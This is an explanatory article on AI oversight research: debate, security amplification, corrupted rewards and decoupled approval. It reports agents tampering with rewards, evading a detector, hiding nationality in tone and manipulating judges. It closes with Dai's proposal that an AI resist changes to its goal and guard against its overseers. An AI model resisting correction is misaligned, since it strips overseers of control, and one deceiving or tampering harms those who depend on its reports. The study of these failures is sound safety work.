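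Eric Langlois, another prizewinner, objected that people who pass messages and pointers around can together carry out any computation. An input could therefore describe a program that the group ends up running. Each person might only replace one symbol with another and see no sign of a problem, while the group as a whole produced whatever the program's author wanted. Langlois suspected that any group able to answer general questions would have this weakness, because so many computer systems have become able to run arbitrary programs by accident. Saunders added that showing people less makes it harder for any of them to notice such an input, so a restriction that protects each person could make the group less secure.

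A group that can run any program doesn't have to run every program it receives, just as an ordinary computer can open a document without executing instructions in it. But the group would need to keep its own instructions separate from the material it was examining, and that may be difficult for someone who sees ten words and doesn't know where they came from.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more general objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He compared the scheme to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese writes fluent replies in it by following written rules. The room may be ordering dinner, but the man can't make it order what he likes, because he doesn't know that it is ordering anything. Similarly, if a group understands something that none of its members do, their good intentions can't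 influence how the group uses that understanding.

Christiano agreed that a giant organisation of well-meaning agents can fail to be well-meaning. He hoped to show that good behaviour survives each step of building the group, but said that the argument wasn't trivial. A recent post from ARC, the research organisation he founded, raises the same difficulty about inspecting neural networks. Deception depends on how a network's parts interact, so no single neuron can be deceptive, and someone could check every neuron in a deceptive network and find nothing. The post concludes that the pieces must be both simple and unable to conspire, and suggests looking for pieces that are independent of one another. Copies of one person who constantly exchange answers are far from independent.

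Even a perfect decomposition would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human overseer. Christiano noted that training an AI to imitate the group could add new ones, which would need a separate solution.

### Splitting up a philosophical argument

The arguments that worry Dai most are about ethics, and it is unclear whether anyone can evaluate those in small pieces. Christiano suggested asking whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b] without reading all three together. This might catch some bad arguments. In the AI's honest answer about future people, for instance, a word changed its meaning partway through. An overseer reading quickly could miss that, but a group that routinely checked whether a word means the same thing in [a] and [b] would have a good chance of finding it. A group without that routine could approve every step separately and do worse than a single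 attentive reader.

Christiano worried about an argument that still seems convincing when people review how they evaluated it, and again when they review that review. No number of rounds of review would protect the group from such an argument. He found it very hard to think of a plausible example that was plainly wrong, and he wasn't sure that such an argument should be called unreasonable. But if everyone in the group shares a mistaken moral intuition, an argument that relies on it might well pass every review.

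Saunders thought that low-bandwidth overseers could handle hard philosophical questions only if people first understood philosophical reasoning well enough to write it down as explicit steps. That is close to solving metaphilosophy. People hoped the scheme would give them time to reach this understanding, but they might need it before they could use the scheme.

Christiano was less demanding. He thought that if amplification works at all, there is about a 50% chance that it relies on an explicit core of reasoning that people understand, rather than a messy core that an AI learns from people. He also thought the system could admit ignorance about a philosophical question or leave it to somebody else. Dai replied that knowing when to do so also takes some philosophical skill.

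Christiano's scheme seems to work at large scale only if big enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, an assumption he states in *Towards formalizing universality*. If some sound reasoning is beyond any team of humans, adding more people won't help, and the restricted overseers start with much less ability than ordinary ones.

### Later work on splitting tasks

Dai, Saunders and Christiano all hoped that experiments would settle some of these disagreements. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) points to early success in summarising books. An AI summarises short passages, then summarises the summaries, until one summary covers the whole book. People can judge each step without reading the whole book. But the passages run to hundreds of words, which makes these people high-bandwidth overseers. A check for attacks may also depend on a detail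 that a summary could safely leave out. The experiment tested whether a task still gets done when it is divided, without anyone trying to corrupt the people judging the summaries.

According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), splitting up questions can also make an AI's stated reasoning more faithful. But the paper leaves open which tasks people can usefully split, and how to ensure the oversight still serves its purpose when they do.

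To get around the problem, other researchers have proposed leaving most of a task to the AI and giving people only the parts on which it has low confidence, but people would never see an attack that the AI was confident about. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) keeps the task whole and divides the judging by expertise. A specialist who can't tell which answer is right may still be able to rule out the ones in her field, and an AI can learn from many such partial judgments.

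Security amplification itself seems to have attracted little further work. Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible, but that meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own. A reader who searched the forum where the proposal appears found one passing mention of either idea in three years.

A much milder restriction, showing the overseer the AI's evidence but not its verdict, has some experimental support. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports that people rely too heavily on an AI when they see its verdict, and that withholding it avoids this. The restriction takes almost no effort and leaves the overseer with all her skills. It wouldn't protect her from evidence that the AI had invented or selected for its effect, because she would still read it.

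## Debate and AI assistance when the judge makes mistakes

An overseer who reads evidence that an AI has chosen for her could ask a second AI to look for flaws in it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei turned this idea into a training method called debate. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI, decides which answer is right. Training rewards the winner, so each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The judge may then recognise an error she would have missed on her own.

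### An opponent who can object

Irving was later chief scientist of AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described how Robert Moses, a powerful New York official, wrote bills containing trick clauses that gave him more power. Legislators noticed the clauses only after passing the bills, when they would have lost face by backing down. Irving thought the trick would have failed if a second Robert Moses had been reading the bills for the other side.

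Debate assumes that misleading a judge is harder than showing her that someone is misleading her. One critic observed that this assumes the judge lacks a whole class of weaknesses. A bug in some computers' networking software lets a malformed message take them over. If a passage of text could do something similar to the judge, the opposing debater's objection would come too late, because she would no longer be weighing objections.

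In 2025, AISI published a plan for using debate. One commenter doubted that two superhuman debaters would settle on explaining subtle truths, and expected them to compete at manipulating the judge instead. Their efforts might not cancel out, since a debater defending a falsehood can choose whatever claims sound best. A co-author of the plan was also unsure what would happen, but thought that splitting a debate into small claims would favour honesty, because a debater could then lose over a single inconsistency and couldn't bury it among other points.

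The debaters might also not point out flaws in each other's arguments. A debater that did this would give up reward, so training that explores enough alternatives should discourage it, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that much exploration.

### What happened when people judged debates

Early results on debate were mixed, according to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates failed to help people with hard reading questions. In 2023, debate did better than a single adviser arguing for one answer when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped both human and AI judges in the same kind of test, and that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. But Kenton and colleagues found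 that when the debaters had no hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat letting an AI judge answer directly.

The hidden text matters because a debater can help the judge just by quoting it. An overseer may see all the evidence and still not understand it, so the tests without a hidden text are closer to her situation.

Carro and colleagues ran such a test with 507 people. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded early research. About half of the participants began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Participants chose between two statements, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single adviser, and chose again. Guessing would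 be correct 50% of the time.

| Arrangement | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then discussion among judges | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The adviser made people more confident without making them more accurate. Debate helped, but the second row probably overstates how much. The "before" figure comes from the same people's earlier answers, and their accuracy happened to start well below 50%. A debate that only confused them into guessing at random would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points, about half of the gain. After a debate, a single judge was still wrong about two times in five.

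Discussion among the judges added nothing to the benefit of the debate. Selecting verdicts by confidence helped more. Carro and colleagues found that 75% of the verdicts in which people were at least 85% confident were right, compared with 61% of all verdicts. An overseer could act only on those confident verdicts, but in the experiment that would have meant setting aside nearly three-quarters of the total.

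In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. AI judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Knowing the persona therefore didn't help the debaters mislead the AI judges, though the debaters hadn't been trained against those judges.

### Slanted rhetoric

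People's verdicts also depend on how a debater argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories, in which one debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side also repeated an early impression, added length, used jargon or committed logical fallacies. These persuasive devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to show which devices worked.

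Only 30% of participants could say afterwards which side had slanted its case. They chose that side 48% of the time, while the other participants chose it 63% of the time, so noticing the slant may have helped. People who said they had relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

This study is weaker evidence against debate than its title suggests. Debate is supposed to protect judges by letting each side point out the other's slant. But Liu and colleagues rewrote only the slanted side's speeches and kept the opponent's original words, so the opponent could not respond to the slant. They also kept only slanted debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, and they had no group that judged the stories without a debate. The result does show that hearing from both sides isn't enough to protect people from rhetoric.

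Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That gap is larger than any the devices produced, but each of the four stories kept the same speaking order throughout, so the truth may have been easier to see in the two stories where the truthful side spoke first.

### AI judges in place of people

Training needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so an AI usually has to act as the judge. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped some AI judges and harmed others. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When several copies of one model discussed a case, outnumbered copies switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than from a wrong answer to a right one. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

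An AI rewarded for convincing a judge can also learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model that faced an AI judge without an opponent began to use impersonation and to announce that the judge was convinced. Such cheating decreased when the model had an opponent. A deliberately weakened judge became nearly as accurate as the standard one when the first debater could answer the opponent's criticism. But the weakened judge's verdicts grew less reliable as training continued, at about the same rate as the standard judge's.

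Irving compares a judge who never improves to a Go opponent of fixed strength. A program that trains only against such an opponent soon learns bad moves that happen to beat that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate can fail even if the judge makes no mistakes. Beth Barnes ran debates between people about physics problems, and some debaters won by using a word in one sense early on and in another sense later. Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no access to what was said after that point, so it can't adjust its meaning to fit the later arguments.

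Another winning strategy was harder to stop. A dishonest debater would present a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither debater could locate. The honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one would reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out. If one step in 100 is false and nobody knows which, checking a random step will find it only 1% of the time. Researchers call this problem obfuscated arguments. Irving said in 2026 that it still had no good solution and that any method in which AIs help supervise AIs might run into it.

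*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which Irving co-wrote, offers a partial solution. One AI breaks its case into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true, so it doesn't have to locate the flaw. The guarantee applies only if small changes in these estimates don't change the conclusion. An argument with 100 independent steps that must all hold doesn't qualify, because its conclusion is about 90% likely if each step is 99.9% likely, but only about 37% likely if each step is 99% likely. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists a trial of this method with human participants as work not yet done.

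*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule for the same kinds of problem. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. If her opponent, Bob, checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of finding one that doesn't. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single mistake could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rule therefore lets Bob object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if he can show this.

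Bob can repeat the process when the papers' own claims need breaking down. If he has a one-in-four chance of success at each level, he will reach an error three levels down once in 64 attempts on average, and about 300 attempts will give him a 99% chance of finding one. With 99 claims at each step, checking everything would mean examining nearly a million claims. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better without assuming more about how people judge.

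*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the opponent and has a single AI prove its work to a checker. It covers tasks that can tolerate a few wrong answers, but leaves open which real tasks do. The checker must also know in principle how to do the task, even if doing it would take too long.

In the example with 66 papers, the result wouldn't change if the judge got two or three of them wrong. But she could easily misjudge 17 if she trusted every paper that used a particular flawed method. Li and colleagues' guarantee takes her answers to the final, simple questions as given, so it doesn't protect against such a systematic error.

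### Allowing for a fraction of wrong answers

Benjamin Hilton and Irving, writing for AISI in May 2025, tried to change debate so that it could tolerate some systematic errors. They treat the overseer as a function

H: X → ΔY,

where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. For each question, H gives the probability of every answer she might return, because she may answer the same question differently on different days.

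Asking her the same question many times and taking the majority answer removes random errors but, as with a committee, not the errors she makes reliably. Hilton and Irving therefore don't assume that her errors will average out. They assume only that there aren't many of them:

the probability that H is wrong on a question drawn from μ is at most ε,

where μ describes how often each question comes up. Nobody needs to know which answers are wrong.

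In this version of debate, Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob also chooses a rule R that marks some questions for rejection. Whenever the overseer is asked a marked question, Bob may replace the overseer's answer with any answer he likes. The only restriction is that R can mark at most a fraction ε of questions, as measured by μ.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of replacements. If the assumption about the overseer's errors is true, Bob's allowance is large enough to replace all of the overseer's wrong answers with the right ones. An argument that survives every allowed set of replacements would therefore survive this correction too. So if Alice wins, her statement would also have won before a judge who made no errors. Whether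 such a judge would reach the truth depends on the rest of the debate's design.

Alice can lose even if her statement is true, because there may be no argument for it that can withstand Bob's replacements. The protocol prevents some wrong answers, but it also leaves unanswered some questions that an ordinary debate would have settled correctly.

R has to give a yes or no answer for every possible question, so Bob can't write it down. Hilton and Irving get around this with an idea from cross-examination. They save a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and ask Cliff whether to reject each question that comes up. Cliff starts afresh each time, so his answers can't change to suit the debate. To check that he stays within the allowance, the organisers also ask him about a random sample from μ. If ε is 1%, he should reject at most about ten of 1,000 sampled questions. However, Cliff must have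 worked out what to reject before the debate begins, and Hilton and Irving weren't sure how to avoid this. They were also less confident about what the protocol would achieve with real debaters, whose ability is limited.

### Ordinary questions and the questions debaters choose

Hilton and Irving pointed out that the protocol is incomplete until someone specifies which questions μ describes. These could be the questions people normally face or the ones that trained debaters put to the judge.

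Suppose there are a million ordinary questions, all equally common, and ε is 1%, so the overseer answers 10,000 of them wrongly. The debaters decide which questions reach her, and a debater with a false claim does best when they come from those 10,000. Training could push debates toward those questions, much as training for approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers miss. In the worst case, she answers every question she receives wrongly, although she would still be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions chosen at random.

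If Bob's allowance is a share of the ordinary questions, he can mark all 10,000. Alice then can't win with a false claim, or with a true one that depends on these questions. If his allowance is a share of the questions that come up in debates, he can replace only one answer in 100 while the overseer gets all of them wrong, so a false claim can win. In that case, the assumption about the overseer's error rate no longer holds.

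Researchers can see which questions trained debaters ask, but they may not have a good description of ordinary questions. Irving also suggested looking for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate's questions differ too much from ordinary ones. He acknowledged that if the questions people most need answered are far from ordinary, such a protocol may be too limited to compete with less cautious systems. Dai replied that this was exactly his concern.

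### Dai's objections to ε

Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known true answers. Irving replied that people can sometimes get better answers by spending more, for example on a larger team with more expertise and more time. If researchers also know μ, they can compare those answers with the overseer's. Suppose such a team rechecks 1,000 of the overseer's answers and disagrees with 12. Her error rate is then probably a little over 1%, not counting mistakes the team shares with her. For the moral questions that worry Dai, those shared mistakes may be the most important ones.

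Irving's other suggestion was for developers to raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this wasn't a great option, but expected developers to set other safety limits in the same way. The method gives Bob the largest allowance that still lets the system do useful work, but it doesn't show that the overseer's real error rate is within that allowance. If the highest workable ε is 0.5% and she is wrong 1% of the time, the guarantee doesn't apply.

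Dai also worried that Bob could replace exactly the answers that matter. He imagined a judge who always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, and a debate about one program. Bob could replace every answer relevant to that program, because these would be a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs. Alice would then lose unless she could prove the result without the judge's help. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and it assumes that Bob chooses his rule after hearing the topic.

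The objection seems serious in the example with a million questions. A dispute about one medicine might depend on 200 of them, and Bob can replace 10,000. Alice could win if Bob had a separate allowance for each topic, but researchers would then need an error rate for each topic. On unfamiliar moral topics, that rate could be far above 1%.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) presents a newer protocol that also accounts explicitly for human error. A person questions one AI and accepts a claim only after it passes a series of checks. The guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these errors together let a false claim through at most 15% of the time in each round, whatever happened in earlier rounds, the claim would survive three rounds at most 0.34% of the time. But users must supply both error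 rates, so Dai's question about measurement applies here too.

### Can philosophy withstand the pressure?

Dai and Irving also discussed in 2025 whether debate could work for philosophy. Dai saw philosophy as people's slow but general method for dealing with unfamiliar questions. He thought its conclusions depend heavily on the path it takes, because people readily accept wrong ideas and are then hard to talk out of them, and he gave the split between analytic and continental philosophy as an example. He hoped that humanity could still make progress if left to itself, but thought the process was fragile and probably couldn't withstand much optimisation from outside. Debaters trained to win a judge's approval would apply that kind of pressure.

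Irving was more optimistic. He suggested turning parts of a subject into formal theories, which people could check on familiar cases and then use in place of some human judgements. Dai replied that there is no quick way to become confident in such a theory. Formal accounts of rational decision-making and of learning from evidence had looked good at first but turned out to have flaws. Irving considered them limited successes, like Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works in a wide range of cases.

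Dai thought it would be disastrous to build an AI that answered every physics question with Newton's theory, especially if an adversary could exploit the errors. He added that in philosophy, people can see that a theory fails on some questions but can't say exactly where it holds.

Irving answered that a system could learn to recognise where a theory stops being reliable. Physicists know the speeds, energies and distances at which they have tested Newton's theory, and they found signs of its limits long before they had relativity or quantum mechanics. If AIs knew a better theory that they couldn't get people to understand, debate could still establish that a question lies beyond the range of the old one, and the system would then decline to answer it. People would lose the benefit of whatever else the AIs knew. Irving accepted that this works only if people can manage without the better theory.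 If several AIs are competing and success requires that theory, those who don't have it will lose.

Declining to answer protects an overseer who can wait, but it helps much less when every option carries a risk, as in Dai's computer game. Physics is also an easier case, because measurements show when a theory is failing. Irving thought puzzle cases played a similar role in philosophy, but people have to judge those cases by intuition, which Dai worries is unreliable there.

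One participant thought that choosing the wrong kind of moral deliberation could waste most of the value of the future, but considered this a separate problem from making debate work. AISI's plan was consistent with that view, since it covered questions about AI research and excluded those that require value judgements. Even a complete success would therefore leave overseers without help on the questions where Dai thinks they are most vulnerable.

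In his 2026 interview, Irving said that none of the methods people were using to have AIs supervise AIs was certain to work at scale. He also thought that current models were poor evidence about what superhuman debaters would do. People can argue for hours and exchange hundreds of points, but the models became much less accurate after a few turns. By then, Irving had co-founded Resolution, an organisation that studies philosophy and supervision by AI. He said that AI development should already have slowed down.

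## Hypothetical, decoupled and idealised overseers

In a debate, a real judge still gives the verdict after hours of listening to two AIs. If they have changed what she values, her verdict will reflect the change. An AI might avoid this problem by predicting what she would have said without its influence, or by learning only from her ratings of actions it didn't take. More ambitiously, it could aim to serve a version of her who thinks in safe conditions and never meets a manipulator.

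### What Hugh would say

Christiano's Arthur chooses the action that he predicts Hugh would rate highest after a few hours at his desk in normal conditions. Nothing Arthur does to the real Hugh changes this hypothetical Hugh. An AI that instead wanted the real Hugh's approval after it acted could gain by changing him so that he rated the action more highly.

Suppose an AI called Arthur can either send its overseer, Hugh, an honest report about a failed project or flatter him for a month until his standards drop. Hugh at his desk, not yet flattered, would rate the report 0.7 and the flattery 0.2. After the month of flattery, he would rate the flattery 0.95. An AI that wanted the real Hugh's later approval would therefore flatter him. Arthur sends the report because it chooses the action that Hugh at his desk would rate higher.

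The hypothetical Hugh still has to learn what he is rating. Christiano's question supposes that Hugh understands the current situation. If that involves reading an argument, a corrupting argument will work on him as well as it would on the real Hugh. Suppose a bad plan comes with an argument that would convince him 80% of the time, and he would rate the plan 0.9 if convinced and 0.1 if not. The plan's expected rating is 0.74, which is higher than the honest report's. Arthur therefore carries out the bad plan, even though the real Hugh never hears the argument.

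The real Hugh is at least unharmed, so he may notice the bad result and correct Arthur. But his colleagues lose a chance to help, because they can't see how an argument affects a Hugh who exists only as a prediction inside Arthur. If the real Hugh had spent the afternoon with a strange argument, they might have noticed a change in him.

Keeping conditions normal limits what the hypothetical Hugh is exposed to, but it also limits how well he can judge. Christiano would allow him extra time and help, which would improve his judgement but also expose him to bad arguments in more ways. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano proposed handling this by making such changes gradually, because small changes are easier to predict.

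Designers must also decide which version of Hugh acts as the overseer. A year of working with AI may already have changed the present Hugh. If they use Hugh as he was when the project began, any later corruption will not affect Arthur, but Arthur will also miss everything Hugh has learned since.

Arthur's evidence about the hypothetical Hugh comes from the real one. In the version that learns from examples, Arthur predicts the rating Hugh will enter later, if he enters one at all. Christiano noted that this depends on Arthur's predictions about himself, because what Arthur does now affects what Hugh does later. Either of two expectations could then be self-fulfilling. If Arthur expects to send the report, he predicts that Hugh will be unchanged and prefer the report, so he sends it. But he could also expect to flatter Hugh, predict that a flattered Hugh will prefer flattery, and therefore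 flatter him. Christiano thought this version was promising but wouldn't have wanted to use it where the stakes were high.

### Telling true feedback from false

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards, and those rewards can be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) covers this problem in general, including faulty sensors, software bugs, and supervisors who have been deceived or improperly influenced. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward.

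In each situation s, there is a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C that turns it into the reward the agent observes:

observed reward = C(s, R(s)).

Where the feedback is sound, C leaves the reward unchanged. In the shower, it turns every reward into 1.

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.2 when it bakes cakes. Both reports may be accurate, or the sensor may reverse every reward, so that showering is really worth 0 and baking 0.8. The two explanations will always predict the same observations. A robot that always showers loses nothing if the first is true and 0.8 if the second is, and these losses are swapped for a robot that always bakes. Choosing by coin toss loses 0.4 on average either way, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller loss.

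Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this. If every combination of true rewards and corruption is possible, no agent can get its worst-case loss below half that of the worst possible agent. An agent can learn only if somebody can rule out some kinds of corruption in advance.

In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) models the problem as a game with two buttons, one of which earns a point. A scorekeeper reports how many points each press earned. After four rounds the reports reverse, either because the buttons have swapped or because the scorekeeper has started lying, and no amount of further play can show which. Similarly, if an AI learns from Hugh's ratings and he switches from preferring careful plans to preferring bold ones, the AI can't tell from the ratings alone whether he has learned something or become corrupt.

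Knowing that feedback might be false doesn't solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about true ones, in a world where it can go anywhere and the observed reward is false in at most two places. They show that it can still do almost as badly as possible. If there are ten places in total, it can lose 0.9 of a possible 1 at every step, because after visiting them all it settles on the one that looks best, which may be one of the two with false rewards.

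An AI that infers what a person wants from what she does can still be unsafe. Some researchers had hoped otherwise, since such an AI would have no reason to corrupt its own evidence, but Everitt and colleagues constructed a counterexample. In one of two situations, the AI always misreads what the person does and concludes that she wants to stay there, and nothing it can observe from the other situation corrects the mistake.

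### Asking from somewhere else

The robot can learn about the shower only while standing in it. Everitt and colleagues address this with decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn about one situation while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful.

Suppose there are two places, each truly worth either 0 or 1, and at most one of them gives false reports. An ordinary robot observes 0 in the first place and 1 in the second. Both reports could be right, or either could be false, so three possibilities remain. A robot with decoupled feedback asks about both places from each place. If it hears "0 and 1" both times, the answer must be right, because a wrong answer would mean both places gave false reports.

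More generally, if at most q places are corrupt, the agent can use the majority answer to learn the true reward of any situation it can ask about from more than 2q places. One place known to be safe is also enough. Everitt and colleagues suggest the laboratory as such a place, because a supervisor could evaluate situations carefully there.

This suggests asking Hugh about the same plan on different occasions. If something distorted his judgement on at most two of five occasions, most of his ratings will be right. But this assumes that the distortion comes from the occasion, as it would if he were tired or had just been talking to a salesman. A persuasive but wrong argument for the plan comes with the plan each time, and if Hugh reads it on all five occasions, he may give the wrong rating on every one. Everitt and colleagues thought their assumption was natural for faulty sensors, but that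 mistaken human evaluations probably needed different assumptions.

An AI also has to use the richer data well. Nik Khah gave language models a verified record of one round, which was enough to show whether the scorekeeper was honest. A model with 72 billion parameters caught the lying scorekeeper every time, but it called an honest scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time when nothing had changed. It answered perfectly when the prompt stated the answer. These were older models that had to reply with one letter and no written reasoning, so current systems may do much better. But an AI that made the same error when checking its overseer for corruption would often reject an honest change of mind.

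### Rating an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adapts this idea to approval. At each step, the agent chooses two actions independently, using the same rule for both. It carries out one, asks the overseer to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

Suppose the agent can either work or tamper. The overseer would honestly rate working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating the agent receives. An ordinary agent gets ratings for what it just did, so it receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, and learns to tamper. A decoupled agent that chooses each action half the time faces four equally likely cases.

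| Action taken | Action rated | Rating received |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 |

The average rating is now 6 for working and 5 for tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, the averages are 1 + 10p and 10p, so the difference is always 1, as it would be without any tampering. The agent therefore learns to work, but slowly, because the added 10s make the ratings noisy. It would need about 200 ratings of each action before a difference of 1 stood out clearly.

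Uesato and colleagues prove that, for one common training method, the agent changes on average exactly as it would if tampering were impossible. Their proof assumes that tampering shifts every action's rating by the same amount. They consider this assumption too strong for many real settings and give the example of a "self-aggrandizing" action, which specifically raises its own rating.

In the example, suppose tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. Working then always gets a rating of 1, and tampering gets 10p on average, where p is the fraction of the time that the agent tampers. If the agent tampers less than 10% of the time, it learns to stop, but above 10% it learns to tamper more. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that their method can tolerate self-aggrandising actions that the agent seldom tries.

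This matters for human overseers because flattery and argument affect ratings differently. An agent that puts Hugh in a good mood may raise all his ratings about equally, and decoupling cancels that out. An argument for a particular plan mostly raises that plan's rating, so decoupling doesn't cancel it out. Decoupling also doesn't protect Hugh from a corrupting argument in a plan's description, because he reads the description when he rates the plan, whether or not the agent ever carries the plan out.

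### Blocks, cameras and loans

Uesato and colleagues tested their method in a simulated three-dimensional world where agents collect apples. The world stored each agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. The table shows the results for one family of training methods and, for comparison, for an ordinary agent with and without a tampering detector.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
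|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately chosen action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards it could not tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement came from approval without decoupling. An agent that seeks approval only for its current action has no reason to look for the blocks, though it will use them if it comes across them. Decoupling reduced tampering further, to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering and presumably bumped into the blocks by accident.

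The detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. A program that watches for signs of a corrupt overseer could fail in the same way if an agent's rewards depended on the program's output.

The approval in these experiments came from a network, not a person, and was accurate by design because the network had already learned the task from secure rewards. A human would have to imagine the consequences of actions the agent never took, which Uesato and colleagues expect to be harder than judging what it did. If the overseer's values have already changed so that she sincerely prefers tampering, a decoupled agent will learn to tamper.

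Farquhar and colleagues later found that a related method failed. They asked a model to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide whether to lend, using only the rewritten text. In their data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. They judged each rewrite by having a separate, frozen copy of the model finish the task. The model in training therefore could not coordinate with its own later steps, but it still learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites, and the frozen copy responded to that tone. The problem did not arise when approval depended only on whether a step looked sensible to the overseer.

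They expect similar trouble if the overseer finishes the task herself in a simulator and bases her approval on the result. An agent that could nudge her would gain by taking the first step of a harmful plan and leading her to complete it without realising. This is a version of the hypothetical Hugh's problem, since the simulated overseer reacts to whatever the agent presents to her.

A further difficulty is that real systems would have to predict approval from examples. Heath (2026) tried this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using a small grid world where an agent can block a camera to score twice. In the original data, agents cheated this way 91.5% of the time under ordinary training. With exact approval, they never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. With learned approval, Heath's best agent never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the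 time. It had trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work, so it may not have learned enough to cheat.

An overseer's feedback can also reinforce the wrong behaviour without any tampering in this sense. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how training on human feedback can strengthen a bias, such as promoting a brand, when the bias tends to appear in better answers. A rater who honestly prefers the better answer also rewards the bias. Choosing separately which action to rate would not obviously help, because the rating is honest and the bias is part of the answer being rated.

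### Dai's hybrid design

All these methods still take the overseer's judgement as the standard. The hybrid design that Dai sketched in 2018 uses the judgement of idealised people instead. His example is a computer emulation of a human brain, living with companions in a virtual world that is familiar, safe and supportive. Nobody can manipulate these people, and they meet strange situations only when they feel ready. The AI's final goal refers to their values in reflective equilibrium, meaning the values they would hold once further thought led to no more revisions.

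Working out what idealised people would conclude takes far more computing power than an early AI would have. Dai's solution was to give the AI a hint that it can serve this goal for now by learning from actual people, by copying them, inferring their values or some other method. Because learning from them is only a means to this goal, the AI may eventually be powerful enough to stop relying on them if they become corrupt, and work out directly what the idealised people would want.

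If a clever argument persuades the chief pharmacist that dispensing errors hardly matter, an approval-directed AI adopts her new standard. A hybrid AI would treat her ratings as evidence about what an idealised pharmacist would want, and could give them less weight once it understood how the argument had persuaded her. It might also change her mind back. Dai mentioned superhuman persuasion as one way an AI could undo corruption, but the pharmacist might find it hard to tell such persuasion from a second attack.

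Dai thought the AI should begin working out the idealised people's wishes as soon as it could, without waiting for real people to start contradicting one another, because real people might all become corrupt in the same direction. Dai also thought it should start protecting itself from real people early, in case they become corrupt in ways it can't yet detect, and should resist any attempt to change its final goal.

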